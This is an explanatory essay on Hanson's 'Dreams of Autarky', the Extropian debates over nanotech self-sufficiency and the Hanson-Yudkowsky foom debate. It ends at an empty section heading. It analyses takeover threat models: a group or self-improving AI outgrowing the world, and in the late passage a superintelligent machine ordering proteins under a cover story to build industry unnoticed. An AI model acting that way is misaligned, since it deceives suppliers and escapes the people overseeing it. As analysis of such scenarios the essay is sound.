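# Robin Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" and the case against self-sufficient takeoff

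## What does "Dreams of Autarky" claim?

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson argues that futurists tend to imagine factories, colonies, computer programs and small groups of inventors that get along, and even get ahead, with very little help from the rest of the world. He expects the real ones to need a great deal of help. Autarky means producing what one needs without trade or other exchange with outsiders. The essay still comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because one of its cases is a small group, perhaps with a self-improving computer program, that outgrows everybody else and takes over.

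Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and work since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people bet on how a question will turn out. In the 1990s he was also a prominent member of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who were at first mostly Californian. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, they looked forward to much longer lives, artificial intelligence, space colonies and the copying of minds into computers, and they took from Friedrich Hayek the view that free exchange brings about progress better than planning does. Their Extropy Institute, founded in 1990, ran an email list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing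 list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. The list's members included Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later Hanson's main opponent on AI.

Hanson was criticizing a movement he belonged to. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) had ranked him first among the movement's thinkers, and *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* records a 1994 exchange in which he doubted that a transition to nanotechnology would be as sudden as Drexler feared. His audience admired Hayek and already knew that trade makes people rich, but Hanson complained that they forgot this when thinking about the future.

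There are two versions of the text. Hanson's post of 9 September 1999 is short and reads like a passing thought. Its main cases are nanotechnology, space colonies, AI and takeover by a small group, and it also discusses private law and "polymath academia", many intellectuals' wish that scholars would specialize less. In September 2001, after comments from ten people whom he thanks by name, Hanson published the longer essay that people now read. It adds an introduction about bias, some figures on manufacturing, a case about digital identity, and a sharper statement of what a takeover by a small group would require. He reposted selections from the essay on his blog in 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky.

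### The argument

The revised essay begins by noting that most people who are clever and well informed by the usual measures expect only modest change in the next century, or doubt that anyone can foresee anything useful about larger changes. Futurists who expect very large changes like to attribute this to bias, saying that their critics indulge in wishful thinking or cannot quite believe that minds are mechanical. Hanson points out that the critics can make the same charge, since belief in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) also looks like wishful thinking. He argues that futurists may claim to be less biased only after searching hard for bias in their own reasoning, and he offers the expectation of autarky as an example of what such a search finds. Hanson counts himself among these futurists, and says that someone who corrects this bias may still expect dramatic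 change, only less dramatic in some respects.

"Dreams of Autarky" traces the bias to a long history of self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and a human body needs only air, water, food and a little warmth from outside. Members of a tribe of a few tens of people depended on one another, but the tribe depended on hardly anyone else, and most of humanity lived this way until a few centuries ago. Then the division of labor, the splitting of work among specialists who depend on one another's output, spread far beyond the tribe. A baker, a weaver and a smith who trade each do their work better than a household that does all three jobs for itself. They also improve faster, because specialists who work close together learn from one another. Towns and then regions specialized too, and a product in a shop today may contain parts from several distant places, each made of materials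 from somewhere else again. The gains from specializing are many times the cost of all that transport, and they are why modern people are so much richer than their ancestors and so much more dependent on others.

Human minds evolved before any of this happened, so most people have a poor sense of how much they depend on strangers. Hanson's evidence is their readiness to restrict foreign trade. He suggests that futurists have the same blind spot and, perhaps without noticing, model the political and economic unit of the future on the self-sufficient tribe.

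Space colonies are the clearest example. Lifting mass into orbit costs so much that any colony founded soon would have to make almost all its own physical goods. Hanson notes that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, yet hardly anyone wants them. Crypto credentials are digital certificates that let people prove one thing about themselves, such as being a good credit risk, while keeping the rest of their identity separate. Hanson expects employers to ask for more, and small leaks to link the separate identities again. Private law would let any two people choose the law that governs their dealings, but those dealings affect others, who will want a say. Only the colonies are autarkic in the economist's sense. The term applies more loosely to the legal and digital cases, where a relationship between people is supposed to stand alone.

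### Genie nanotech and the arithmetic

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described bacteria-sized factories that could roam and turn whatever they found into food. He later preferred refrigerator-sized factories that would make almost any consumer good from a few standard chemicals and a design file. Hanson uses the term "genie nanotech" for small, fully automatic factories that make almost any product, including copies of themselves, from simple feedstocks. With such factories, the global network of mines, plants, warehouses and dumps would shrink to the movement of feedstocks, data and consumers.

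Hanson objects that one name is used for two inventions. The first is atomic precision, a better kind of machine tool. The second is a genie factory, which must also work out how to build any design it receives, check its quality, deal with the waste and recover from errors, all without human help. That takes artificial intelligence far beyond anything that existed in 2001.

Much of the promise depends on the second invention, because atomic precision by itself would only make manufacturing capital cheap. Hanson writes that manufacturing takes about 15% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the physical capital used in manufacturing about 5%. If an input that absorbs a share *s* of income became free and nothing else changed, the same resources would yield 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Free manufacturing capital, with *s* at 0.05, would therefore raise income by a little over 5%. Hanson has the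 world economy doubling every fifteen years or so, which is about 4.7% a year, so this gain equals some thirteen months of ordinary growth. Making all of manufacturing free, including labor and design, would raise income by about 18%, or three and a half years' growth.

Hanson gives no source for the 5%, but he had worked out a similar figure on the list. In a message headed *Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary*, Hanson (2000) replied to a claim that the first company to build an assembler, Drexler's hypothetical machine for placing atoms, could dominate the economy. He wrote that manufacturing was about 17% of the US economy, and that all non-human capital earned about 30% of income, with physical capital probably earning 20%. Physical capital in manufacturing therefore earned roughly 3.5%. The inputs are rough, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. The Economic Policy Institute's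 *Manufacturing gross output and GDP as a share of national GDP, 1997–2013* puts manufacturing at 15.1% of US GDP in 2000 and 13.9% in 2001, so the essay's 15% was about right and the 17% a little high. Thomas's *U.S. Production*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, puts the share at 10.0% in 2025. If capital still takes a third of that, as in the essay, free capital could now save at most about 3% of GDP.

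John Clark, another list member, objected that the sum left out too much, because a machine that can make anything on the spot also replaces farming, much of transport and construction, and many repairmen. Hanson (2000) replied sarcastically in *No nanotech before AI* that Clark's version of the technology seemed to cook dinner and give haircuts, while his own was just a set of very precise factories that somebody would still have to learn to use. He conceded that cheap labor in every industry, from AI or from uploading (copying human minds into computers), would be "a huge deal". Clark was surely right about transport. Hanson himself says in a later paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, that small factories in or near homes would remove most of the cost of moving products. But the same paper supports Hanson's main point, because it splits genie nanotech into separate assumptions: atomic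 precision, general-purpose plants, local production, plants so cheap that they mostly stand idle, and plants that copy themselves in much less than a year. Local production already requires almost complete automation, including repairs.

The arithmetic values what people buy now, at roughly the quantities they buy now, so it measures how much richer consumers would be. It does not measure what one owner of such a factory could do to everybody else, a limit that Clark did not press. Hanson grants this in the later paper, where he says that self-reproduction could give a large, sudden and destabilizing cost advantage to the first commercial or military power to get it. The size of the advantage would depend on costs just beforehand, and its suddenness would depend on how fast the plants reproduced, how far ahead the first group was and whether product designs were ready to use.

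### Turing-test AI and the local singularity

The Turing test checks whether a computer can pass for a human in a remote conversation. Hanson uses "Turing-test AI" to mean a single software module with broad common sense and human-like general ability. He is interested in where knowledge sits in an economy. Some of it is in small pieces of software and hardware, which are cheap to run and copy but expensive to adapt because each works only in the setting its makers had in mind. The rest is in trained people, who are expensive to employ but worth the cost because their common sense lets them adapt. Firms had therefore given heavy calculation to machines and kept tasks that need general knowledge for people. Turing-test AI would combine a person's adaptability with the low cost of software.

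Here autarky means not depending on context. An ordinary program relies on the programs and people around it, whereas a module with common sense would contain the context it needs. Hanson thought that copying human minds might achieve this, and he called the prospects of other approaches in the near future "not encouraging". His argument for that is thin. He cites the field's failure to succeed by the time it had expected to, and the difficulty of attempts such as Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Both are evidence of what programmers had achieved by 2001. The economic argument shows only that dividing knowledge between machines and people had cost less so far.

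Hanson uses the term "local singularity" for a sudden advance that lets one group outgrow and take over the rest of the world. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every two hundred thousand years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every fifteen years or so in the last century, and he thinks it "not crazy" to expect another acceleration. But he doubts it would happen in one place, because the parts of the familiar economy grow together. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, and the work continues because a richer world can spend more on it, with money and ideas that come from everywhere. When regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

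A small group can escape this pattern only if two conditions hold. Progress in its area of technology must depend only on advances in that same area, which a few researchers can keep producing at will. Great progress in that area alone must also be enough to let the group take over the world. Hanson observes that no technology had yet met both conditions. Either condition can hold without the other. A group might improve its chess programs indefinitely without outside help but gain no power outside chess, and a weapon that would win any war might need the whole world's industry to perfect it. Hanson made a related argument in a 1998 paper. According to its abstract, a technology can bring on explosive growth early only if it greatly raises the return on even the worst investment the world expects to make, so it must improve almost every form of capital.

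In these cases, "autarky" covers two kinds of independence. Supply independence means being able to run and grow without chips, power, materials or labor from outsiders. Genie factories and space colonies would need it. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a complete form of it, in which AI systems have their own mines, factories and robots and could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. She adds that supply independence comes in degrees, depending on how many people the systems still need and how expert those people must be. Innovation independence means being able to keep advancing without discoveries made by outsiders. The first condition of the local singularity requires this second kind.

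A group can be self-sufficient in supplies but not in ideas, or the reverse. Hanson's space colony would import almost no matter from Earth but could receive any amount of data, so it could produce its own supplies while relying on other people's ideas. A secretive laboratory might make all its own discoveries while buying chips and electricity like any other customer. This distinction matters for reading the essay because the two conditions don't concern supply. A group heading for a takeover can buy on the world market until quite late, and evidence that it could not make its own chips would not show that its research depends on anyone else's.

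### Three claims in one

"Dreams of Autarky" makes claims about how futurists think, how isolated groups perform, and what people will choose. Each claim needs different evidence and could be true or false independently of the others.

Other work gives some support to the diagnosis of bias. *Taxing the rich*, a study of public attitudes to taxation, draws on research into "folk economics", which holds that ordinary people think much more about how wealth is divided than about how it is produced, and tend to see one person's gain as another's loss. Someone who thinks that way will underrate trade, but it is a further step to say that he will overrate self-sufficient machines, and another to say that technically trained readers of Hayek will do so. The evolutionary explanation is shakier. Gavrilets and Seabright (2025), in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, model how such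 beliefs spread and find that when people meet at random, the more accurate belief drives out the less accurate one. Mistaken beliefs can last where people interact with others like themselves or conform to those around them. A tribal past may therefore explain where an intuition came from, but something else must explain why it survives among people who live by trade.

If Hanson is right that futurists find self-sufficient factories too easy to picture, they have a reason to recheck their forecasts, and other people have a reason to discount them. But we can't learn from this bias whether such a factory would work. That depends on the factory itself, so the distinction between atomic precision and full automation supports his case more than his point about tribes does.

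Hanson claims that small isolated units are getting more capable, but that small connected ones are too, and "remain far more capable". *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) provides something like a historical test. It found that among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. The usual explanations are that more people means more inventors, and more learners means less risk that a skill dies out. Groups in contact can also combine what they know. The evidence for small societies is disputed. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) cites findings on both sides about whether larger populations have more kinds of tools, and notes that the link may hold better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

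Even if the historical pattern is right, it doesn't cover every kind of group. Kremer's societies could not learn from each other at all, while a company can read everything its rivals publish and publish nothing itself. The pattern also depends on the number of inventors, and a group that could copy its researchers like software might have few human members but many inventors. Hanson knew this possibility well, having predicted in a 1994 article that uploaded minds would multiply quickly and cheaply. His claim is about as reliable as such claims can be for groups of human researchers who cut themselves off. It is much less reliable for a group that takes in ideas without sharing its own, or one that can copy its researchers.

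Hanson says that high levels of autarky "are not physically impossible", but he expects that people will seldom think the benefits worth the costs, just as many people dream of a life of ease on a tropical island and very few go. He qualifies each of his closing predictions with "may". Specialists may continue to dominate intellectual life, and private law and crypto credentials may stay marginal. Factories may improve gradually, without a sudden genie revolution. Nearby space may stay empty until sending mass there is cheap, and the distant stars may stay empty for far longer. Software may become "collectively much smarter than people" long before anyone "bothers" to build a single module that can pass a Turing test. (The word "collectively" was added in 2001.) The word "bothers" shows that Hanson is predicting what people will think is worth the trouble.

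This is a sensible forecast about buyers, firms and settlers, and it explains why Antarctica has no self-sufficient towns. But it hardly applies to a group that wants to take over the world. Such a group would see that a foreign supplier could cut it off, and might pay heavily to do without one, even though an ordinary firm would use the supplier to save money. Most people would choose to keep trading, but a takeover needs only one group that would not. Against such a group, Hanson has to rely on the claim that isolated units perform worse. In the 1999 post he even made a point for the other side, that the tribes of the human past "had much to fear from strong dependence on neighboring tribes", but he left it out of the revision.

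## How did other transhumanists answer it?

Hanson was arguing against self-sufficient machines three years before he wrote "Dreams of Autarky". In September 1996, he and other members of the Extropians list debated whether nanotechnology would end trade, and parts of the essay already appear there in outline. Only a handful of people took part, so their arguments don't necessarily represent the opinion of the movement.

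### Dropping out of the economy

Lyle Burkhead, whom Hanson later thanked in the essay, was the strongest sceptic. Burkhead (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, argued that a machine able to make anything would be equivalent to the economy of a large industrial country. He measured an economy by its number of jobs, put the requirement at a hundred million, and thought Japan was about the smallest country that could make practically everything. John Clark (1996) disagreed in a reply under the same title, arguing that making an object takes only the ability to put its parts in place undamaged and the information about where they go. He calculated that a machine the size of a beach ball, copying itself once a month, would match the volume of the Earth in six years. The arithmetic is right (it takes about 75 doublings), but it assumes a finished design and unlimited materials. Many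 of Burkhead's hundred million jobs consist of producing the information that Clark takes as given.

Dan Clemmensen expected nanotechnology to make almost any product cheaper to produce at home than to ship from a factory. A household would then need only designs, matter and energy, and he thought all three would be free or nearly so. Anyone who wished could leave the global economy and live lavishly by the standards of 1996. Agriculture, construction, manufacturing, the energy industry and goods transport would disappear, along with most of banking, which exists to serve those industries.

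Hanson asked Clemmensen to defend the claim about shipping, and pointed out that inventing products, marketing them and retooling for them also cost money. He added that a life outside the economy might be lavish by old standards and still poor compared with life inside it, just as he and Clemmensen could already live as mountain men with guns and flashlights. Clemmensen answered that a mountain man spends much of his time making a living, whereas the owner of a nanotech factory would spend almost none. He suggested that people might share designs the way cooks trade recipes. Hanson replied that only intelligent machines could make life that easy, so Clemmensen could not be describing early nanotechnology.

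They also disagreed about speed. Peter McCluskey, another of those thanked in the essay, thought expecting the first assemblers to be easily programmed, general-purpose devices was as silly as expecting the first computer to run Smalltalk, a much later programming language. Clemmensen argued that the first assembler, unlike the first computer, would help build the second. Hanson had already granted that there would be such feedback, but he denied that it implied fast change, because people must still imagine, design, test and tune each new machine. If that work takes five years, a new generation of factory will arrive only every five years, even if each factory can build the next in an afternoon.

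Clemmensen took the point seriously enough to restate his case as a set of premises. After reading Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*, he considered it proven in theory that an assembler could be used to build a factory, and that one factory could build another. He considered two further premises unproven: that people could build the first assembler with ordinary tools, and that they would develop capable design software. He credited his discussions with Hanson for making him state the software premise, which he called a "professional judgement" and which his argument for rapid feedback requires.

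### "One NanoDream, Deconstructed"

Later the same day, in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Hanson (1996) listed what he thought Clemmensen, Clark and a third member, Rich Artym, were assuming. Their device would have to break down ordinary matter into feedstock, scan any object up to the size of a house, plan how to build it, retool itself, build with few errors, and repair or replace itself. It would also have to be smaller than a house and copy itself in less than a year from what an acre of land provides.

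Hanson had little doubt that such a device would eventually be possible. Most of the conditions he listed concerned the society around it. Copyright on designs would have to be weak, but property rights in land would have to be strict and cheap to enforce. Free designs would have to be nearly as good as private ones, and local production nearly as efficient as distant specialized production. Most people would need to own an acre, which they could not do if uploaded minds multiplied or if wealth were very unequal. They would also have to be able to pay to defend their land, and they would have to prefer a private plot of gadgets to city life. Hanson asked how likely it was that all of these conditions would be met.

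The question is a strong challenge because probabilities multiply. If a forecast needs ten independent conditions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%. But Hanson's conditions are not independent, and some may not be needed. Clemmensen removed scanning and automatic planning from the list because people could share designs made from scratch. Artym objected to nearly every item. He thought copyright would be unenforceable, and that public designs might well be better than private ones, as he believed free compilers already were. His main complaint was that Hanson had changed the technology but kept twentieth-century institutions. This is a fair criticism of treating the conditions as independent, because a machine that could make anything would itself put pressure on copyright and property. But it doesn't show how those institutions would change, and Artym mostly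 asserted that they would change as he expected. Hanson replied that he could not just take Artym's word, that some nanotech abilities would arrive well before others, and that it was the dreamers' job to spell out their assumptions.

Clemmensen conceded more than Artym. He agreed that all these assumptions "and more" must hold, and he thought the dream unlikely, but only because he expected a superintelligent machine to arrive first. He added that the rival forecast, in which the existing economy absorbs nanotechnology without a revolution, also rests on many assumptions, which he thought at least as tenuous. He didn't list them in that post, but the point is sound, since a gradual future also requires many conditions to hold together. It seems simpler mainly because it resembles the present.

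Clemmensen also corrected Hanson's account of his claim. He had said that anyone could drop out, and he did not know how many would. Hanson retorted that people had long been able to drop out, and Clemmensen then specified that he meant a comfortable life "without effort". They disagree less about this narrower claim than it seems, since Hanson's later essay also accepts that self-sufficiency is possible, though he doubts that many people will choose it. But Clemmensen had also predicted the end of whole industries, which would require most of their customers to leave.

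### Would people with genie factories still trade?

Burkhead (1996) thought people would still trade even if everyone owned a machine that could make what they needed. His "Gradient Theorem", in *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, starts with an economy of self-sufficient owners, like barons on early feudal estates who made their own food, clothes and horseshoes. He assumed that the machines use energy, take time, cost something to retool, and need some skill and effort from the user, more for some products than for others. People would then become good at different things, as they do with computers, and would gain by specializing, so self-sufficiency would be unstable. Burkhead called the assumption about skill crucial, and admitted that there would be no need for trade if a machine needed no effort at all.

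Burkhead's claim is too strong as a theorem. Differences in effort lead to trade only when the gain exceeds the cost of trading, and Clemmensen's whole case was that shipping would cost more than it saved. For designs, however, the argument is stronger than Burkhead made it. Suppose one owner needs an hour to design a chair and four hours to design a lamp, and a second owner needs the reverse. Working alone, each spends five hours. If each does the easier design and sends the other a copy, each spends one hour. Even two owners with identical skills would save half their time by sharing. Clemmensen's drop-outs, who live on designs that other people give away, would therefore have supply independence but not innovation independence, so they would not be fully autarkic.

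Burkhead returned to the subject in April 1999, five months before Hanson's essay. Billy Brown, a list member, had suggested that a general-purpose fabricator in a sealed environment would remove the need for many different factories. Burkhead asked who would make the sealed environment, the computers and the building around them. This series of questions ends only with a plant that can make every one of its own parts. In *Geniebusters* (1999), however, Brown agreed completely that inventing nanotechnology would not inevitably lead to genie machines and the end of economics.

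Burkhead's larger claim was that the dream depended on free intelligence, and that atoms were a distraction. He argued that either people must program the robots, which is labor, or the robots make their own decisions and will not work unless somebody pays them. He imagined ordering the chief executive of Exxon to lay a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to his back yard, and asked why an Exxon staffed by mite-sized robots of human intelligence would be any more obedient. He was right about where the difficulty lay, and Hanson's essay makes a similar distinction between atomic precision and automation. But he was wrong to call the impossibility of free robot labor "a logical point", because whether a machine wants wages depends on how its makers build it. Burkhead himself allowed that its owner might "find some other way to motivate" it.

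Hanson returned to the same argument in November 2003, when he circulated a draft of "Five Nanotech Social Scenarios" on the list's successor. The published paper separates the assumptions behind genie nanotech and considers more fully than the essay what trade would look like if they held. General-purpose plants would displace specialized ones only if being cheap to design and mass-produce outweighed the specialized plants' efficiency. Hanson expected that if there were a capable plant in or near every home, most of the cost of goods would lie in design, marketing and regulation, as with software. People would produce their goods at home but depend heavily on strangers for the designs, and might spend most of their income on a "lifestyle package" of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars. Companies that owned the technical standards for the plants would hold a commanding position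 in the economy, as he thought Intel and Microsoft did in personal computers.

Clemmensen (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, liked the draft but held to his old view that anyone content with free designs could live outside the economy. He now made an exception for medical care, because designing anything for the human body would take a huge amount of extra work. This is a large exception, since a drop-out who falls ill needs the hospitals, drugs and doctors of the economy he has left. Clemmensen also pressed Hanson on the cost of energy, which was missing from the draft's lists of remaining costs but is included in the published version. He doubted that self-reproduction was a separate assumption, because he thought it followed from atomic precision and general-purpose plants. Whether it does depends on how general the plants are. Hanson's paper counts a plant that makes most kinds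 of mattresses as general to a degree, and such a plant could not make another like itself. Another contributor remarked that molecular nanotechnology scenarios always assume self-copying very early, and often a fast takeoff too, though some smart people expected design problems to slow the flow of products to a trickle.

### Takeover by a small group

The 1996 argument was about households that want to be left alone. When Hanson posted "Dreams of Autarky" in September 1999, people who replied immediately discussed the local singularity, a scenario in which a small group uses its independence against everyone else.

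David Blenkinsop answered the next day. He agreed that dreams of the future often involve unusual independence, but gave a more ordinary reason: ignoring interdependence makes a complicated world simpler to think about. He said Hanson had done the same by calling living things autonomous and leaving out their ecology. Hanson replied that he had meant relatively autonomous. In his 1999 post, biology creates "largely autonomous creatures", and in the 2001 essay they are "relatively-autonomous". That correction is small, but Blenkinsop's explanation competes with Hanson's. Forecasters may leave out trade to keep a model simple, not necessarily because they have a tribal mindset, and they can put it back when somebody points out the omission.

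Blenkinsop next objected that military coups are a precedent for takeover by a small group. The leader of a coup seizes the connections that control a country's soldiers and tanks without having to manufacture any tanks, so a group can take power while depending entirely on other people's production. Hanson didn't address this dependence in his reply. He wrote that people have feared coups since ancient times and are alert to squelch them, whereas those who worry about a local singularity claim that few people would be watching for the decisive advance or able to stop it. Hanson found this claim hard to take seriously, but the 2001 essay includes it in the condition that the group's progress happen "quickly and at-first-quietly enough" that nobody can stop it.

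Blenkinsop also suspected that Hanson was using interdependence to ward off a frightening prospect. He imagined someone a century earlier who feared that radio would help an empire conquer the world, and so predicted that it would be too difficult to adopt, though armies did adopt it. The analogy doesn't fit Hanson's argument, which relied on the technology's costs rather than its danger. Blenkinsop was right that the essay does not prove a takeover impossible, but Hanson had not said that it did. They agreed on the main point, that technology advances by halting trial and error and that this is evidence against conquest by technology alone. Hanson was puzzled about why others on the list had such different intuitions.

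Yudkowsky replied on 17 September that the difference came from how people visualized the technology. He too doubted that a small laboratory could take over the world. He thought the smallest plausible unit was a small country or a very large laboratory, like one a major corporation might have, and that a large country was more likely. He made an exception for the case where AI had already partly automated design by the time of the assembler breakthrough. Hanson wrote "Fair enough" and said he had incorporated the comment. The original post had referred to "one small group", but in the 2001 essay "a small country or large corporation" makes the sudden advances.

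Hanson adopted the group size but left out the exception, which matters more. A group needs thousands of engineers because design is slow, skilled work. If software does much of that work, the number of people in the group is a poor guide to what it can do. Clemmensen's case had rested on the same premise in 1996, and Burkhead had attacked it in April.

Yudkowsky thought that even a primitive form of nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries. Hanson thought this vastly underestimated the difficulty, and compared it to the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain trying and failing to take over the world in every episode. They did not settle the question, and neither supported his estimate with much argument. The disagreement bears on Hanson's diagnosis because somebody who believes that a weapon is decisive will expect its first owner to win, whatever he thinks about the division of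 labor.

### Depending on other people's ideas

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, urged others to question existing social and economic systems and test new ones, so that they would not depend on solutions from groups with incompatible values. In July 2000 Hanson called this an apparent dream of autarky. He wrote that anyone who wants a rich, high-tech life will depend on what other groups produce: "Otherwise you're the Amish". Hanson's economic point is hard to fault, but Sandberg had identified a drawback of dependence that prices do not capture, and a group that distrusts its suppliers' values may, like the Amish, accept being poorer.

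Chris Hibbert's comments later that month were friendlier and went deeper. He found the essay plausible and its treatment of space colonies sobering, but he thought Hanson had underemphasized how much people depend on one another for inventions and discoveries as well as goods. This was relevant because Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Joy worried that somebody would get far enough ahead to take over before the rest caught up. Hanson replied that he had given the point less emphasis because the case "isn't quite as strong here, though it is reasonably strong".

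He did not say why it was weaker, but a likely reason is that ideas spread more easily than goods and can be used without giving anything in return. A laboratory's researchers can still read other people's work after they stop publishing their own, but a country loses its imports as soon as it stops trading.

The admission concerns the part of the argument that matters most for AI. A project whose software improves itself can buy its supplies, so it mainly needs innovation independence. Its lead can grow if the system makes most of its improvements itself, but will tend to shrink if most come from discoveries made elsewhere, which rivals can also use. Hanson first stated this requirement openly in the 2001 essay, where he thanks Hibbert. No technology had made such a takeover possible by then, but this did not show whether software that designs software would be the first.

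## How did Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over self-sufficiency in 2008?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued that self-improving software could be the first technology to let one project outgrow the rest of the world, and Hanson argued that this was very unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, which ran for about a month on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared.

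Both men used "foom" to mean an AI system's very fast rise through self-improvement. In Hanson's summary, a machine can rewrite its own program and redesign its own hardware, and it gets better at this as it gets smarter. A single computer might then go in a few days from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky later wrote that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well. Locality is the degree to which the gains from a foom stay with one project or system instead of spreading through the economy. A foom need not be local, since a whole economy of AI systems might speed up together.

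Hanson thought locality was "the real sticking point". He saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary firm, UberTool Corp, which was a business version of the local singularity in his essay. The firm has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

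The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to help them think, and so design better computers. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools need "thousands of small insights" before they work well, and that those insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

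Engelbart never tried to take over the world or to withhold his inventions from it, so his career tests whether the gains from better tools compound inside a small team but provides little evidence about secrecy. Hanson included secrecy in a list of factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. Firms that buy inputs from one another share their gains with their suppliers, leaks let rivals copy the best design, and common standards make the leaks easier to use. He thought farming and industry had spread their benefits more widely than the origin of life, whose winner seems to have eliminated every competitor, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but wanted to add the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

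Yudkowsky also used that addition to explain Engelbart's failure. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but most of the work of writing is thinking of them, and people using Engelbart's tools still had to do that with the same brains as before. Engelbart's team also got most of its progress from outside. Yudkowsky calculated that if a firm creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work adds only 0.5% to the total. He and Hanson therefore largely agreed about why UberTool would fail. Yudkowsky thought the case would be different if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work outsiders now do.

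### Absorbing the supply chain

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to physical production in "Total Nano Domination", posted on 27 November. However good Engelbart's software became, he would still have bought his chips from Intel and his electricity from a utility. Making his own would have been expensive, but because he bought them, he could not use his improvements to make the chips better or the power cheaper. A group compounds only the gains it makes in-house. A nanotechnology group whose factory builds solar cells and copies of itself from the matter around it no longer needs outside suppliers, so each improvement can speed up the next.

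This gives supply independence a benefit, because an independent group can improve a wider range of things. Hanson's essay treats independence only as a drawback.

Yudkowsky then weakened his own case. Suppose a hundred groups are racing and one gets self-copying machines a week before the rest. He cited a calculation by Robert Freitas that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but the winner would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing, and a week might be far too short for that. Self-replication also comes by degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from somebody else. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, no country would suddenly be the only one with self-replication, and their nuclear missiles would still deter attack by crude nanotechnology. He found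 this gradual path believable mainly because design and debugging would remain hard after manufacturing had become easy, a point Hanson had made to Clemmensen in 1996.

In Yudkowsky's account, the danger returns when a group produces its own research as well as its own supplies. He imagined a state that gets working uploads a day before its rivals and runs them at ten thousand times human speed. The uploads could do more than a year of research in an hour, and could use that time to make themselves faster. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, and used it only to show why races become less stable as each competitor does more for itself. He also granted that if most of the research any group uses comes from outside, a 50% advantage "doesn't cascade much".

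Hanson posted selections from "Dreams of Autarky" the same day, adding only that their relevance "should be obvious" and that his next post would speak more directly. In the comments, Yudkowsky responded to the essay's point about automation. He wrote that automating one step helps little while people do the others, because the line still runs at human speed and the firm still needs a human resources department. He thought nanotechnology would make it easier to remove the people altogether, and that the enormous number of operations would be a reason to do so. Even so, he expected a trend like the one in DNA sequencing, with operators supervising larger and larger systems until, in some cases, the operators were no longer needed.

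Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected automation to increase gradually. Hanson added that automated production need not be local, since different groups might each automate one stage and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialists, even though sending data costs almost nothing and specialized hardware is much faster at many tasks. He wondered whether Hanson was simply used to seeing goods move around. Hanson said that computing and manufacturing had both existed long enough to adapt to their circumstances, and that nobody knew which way those circumstances would change.

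Hanson's distinction still holds, since a factory with no workers may have as many suppliers as before. But Yudkowsky's example shows that people may not divide the work among distant specialists even when transport is very cheap.

### Large plants and small ones

Hanson continued the argument on 2 December in "Whither Manufacturing?". Many people in the 1970s had expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because calculation was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the trouble of administering a shared machine, and buyers preferred personal computers even though these cost more per calculation. Hanson thought futurists had since generalized too far from this case and now expected everything to become personal and local.

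Hanson knew of no such general law. In plants that process bulk materials, throughput grows roughly with the volume of the equipment, while the cost of making and managing it grows with the surface area. Cost therefore rises as about the two-thirds power of throughput. Doubling every dimension of a tank gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a plant scaled up this way has about half the cost per unit. A plant with a thousandth of the throughput has about ten times the cost per unit. Small plants can still win by saving on transport, delivering sooner, offering more variety or escaping regulation, and governments sometimes favor them to avoid depending on foreigners. Hanson warned against confident forecasts that rest on one or two of these factors.

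The same warning applies to the power law, which describes tanks and pipes. A factory made of identical microscopic machines might cost roughly in proportion to their number, in which case a larger factory would bring no such saving.

Hanson argued that the more manufacturing depends on distant suppliers, the harder it will be for a superintelligent machine to build what it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky thought the machine could order a few proteins from a commercial laboratory under a cover story and use them to start its own molecular industry. Hanson replied that this assumes a week-old machine, whose only visible act was to order some proteins, would know how to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. By then they were arguing more about where the machine's knowledge would come from than about factories.

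### Why AI might stay in one place

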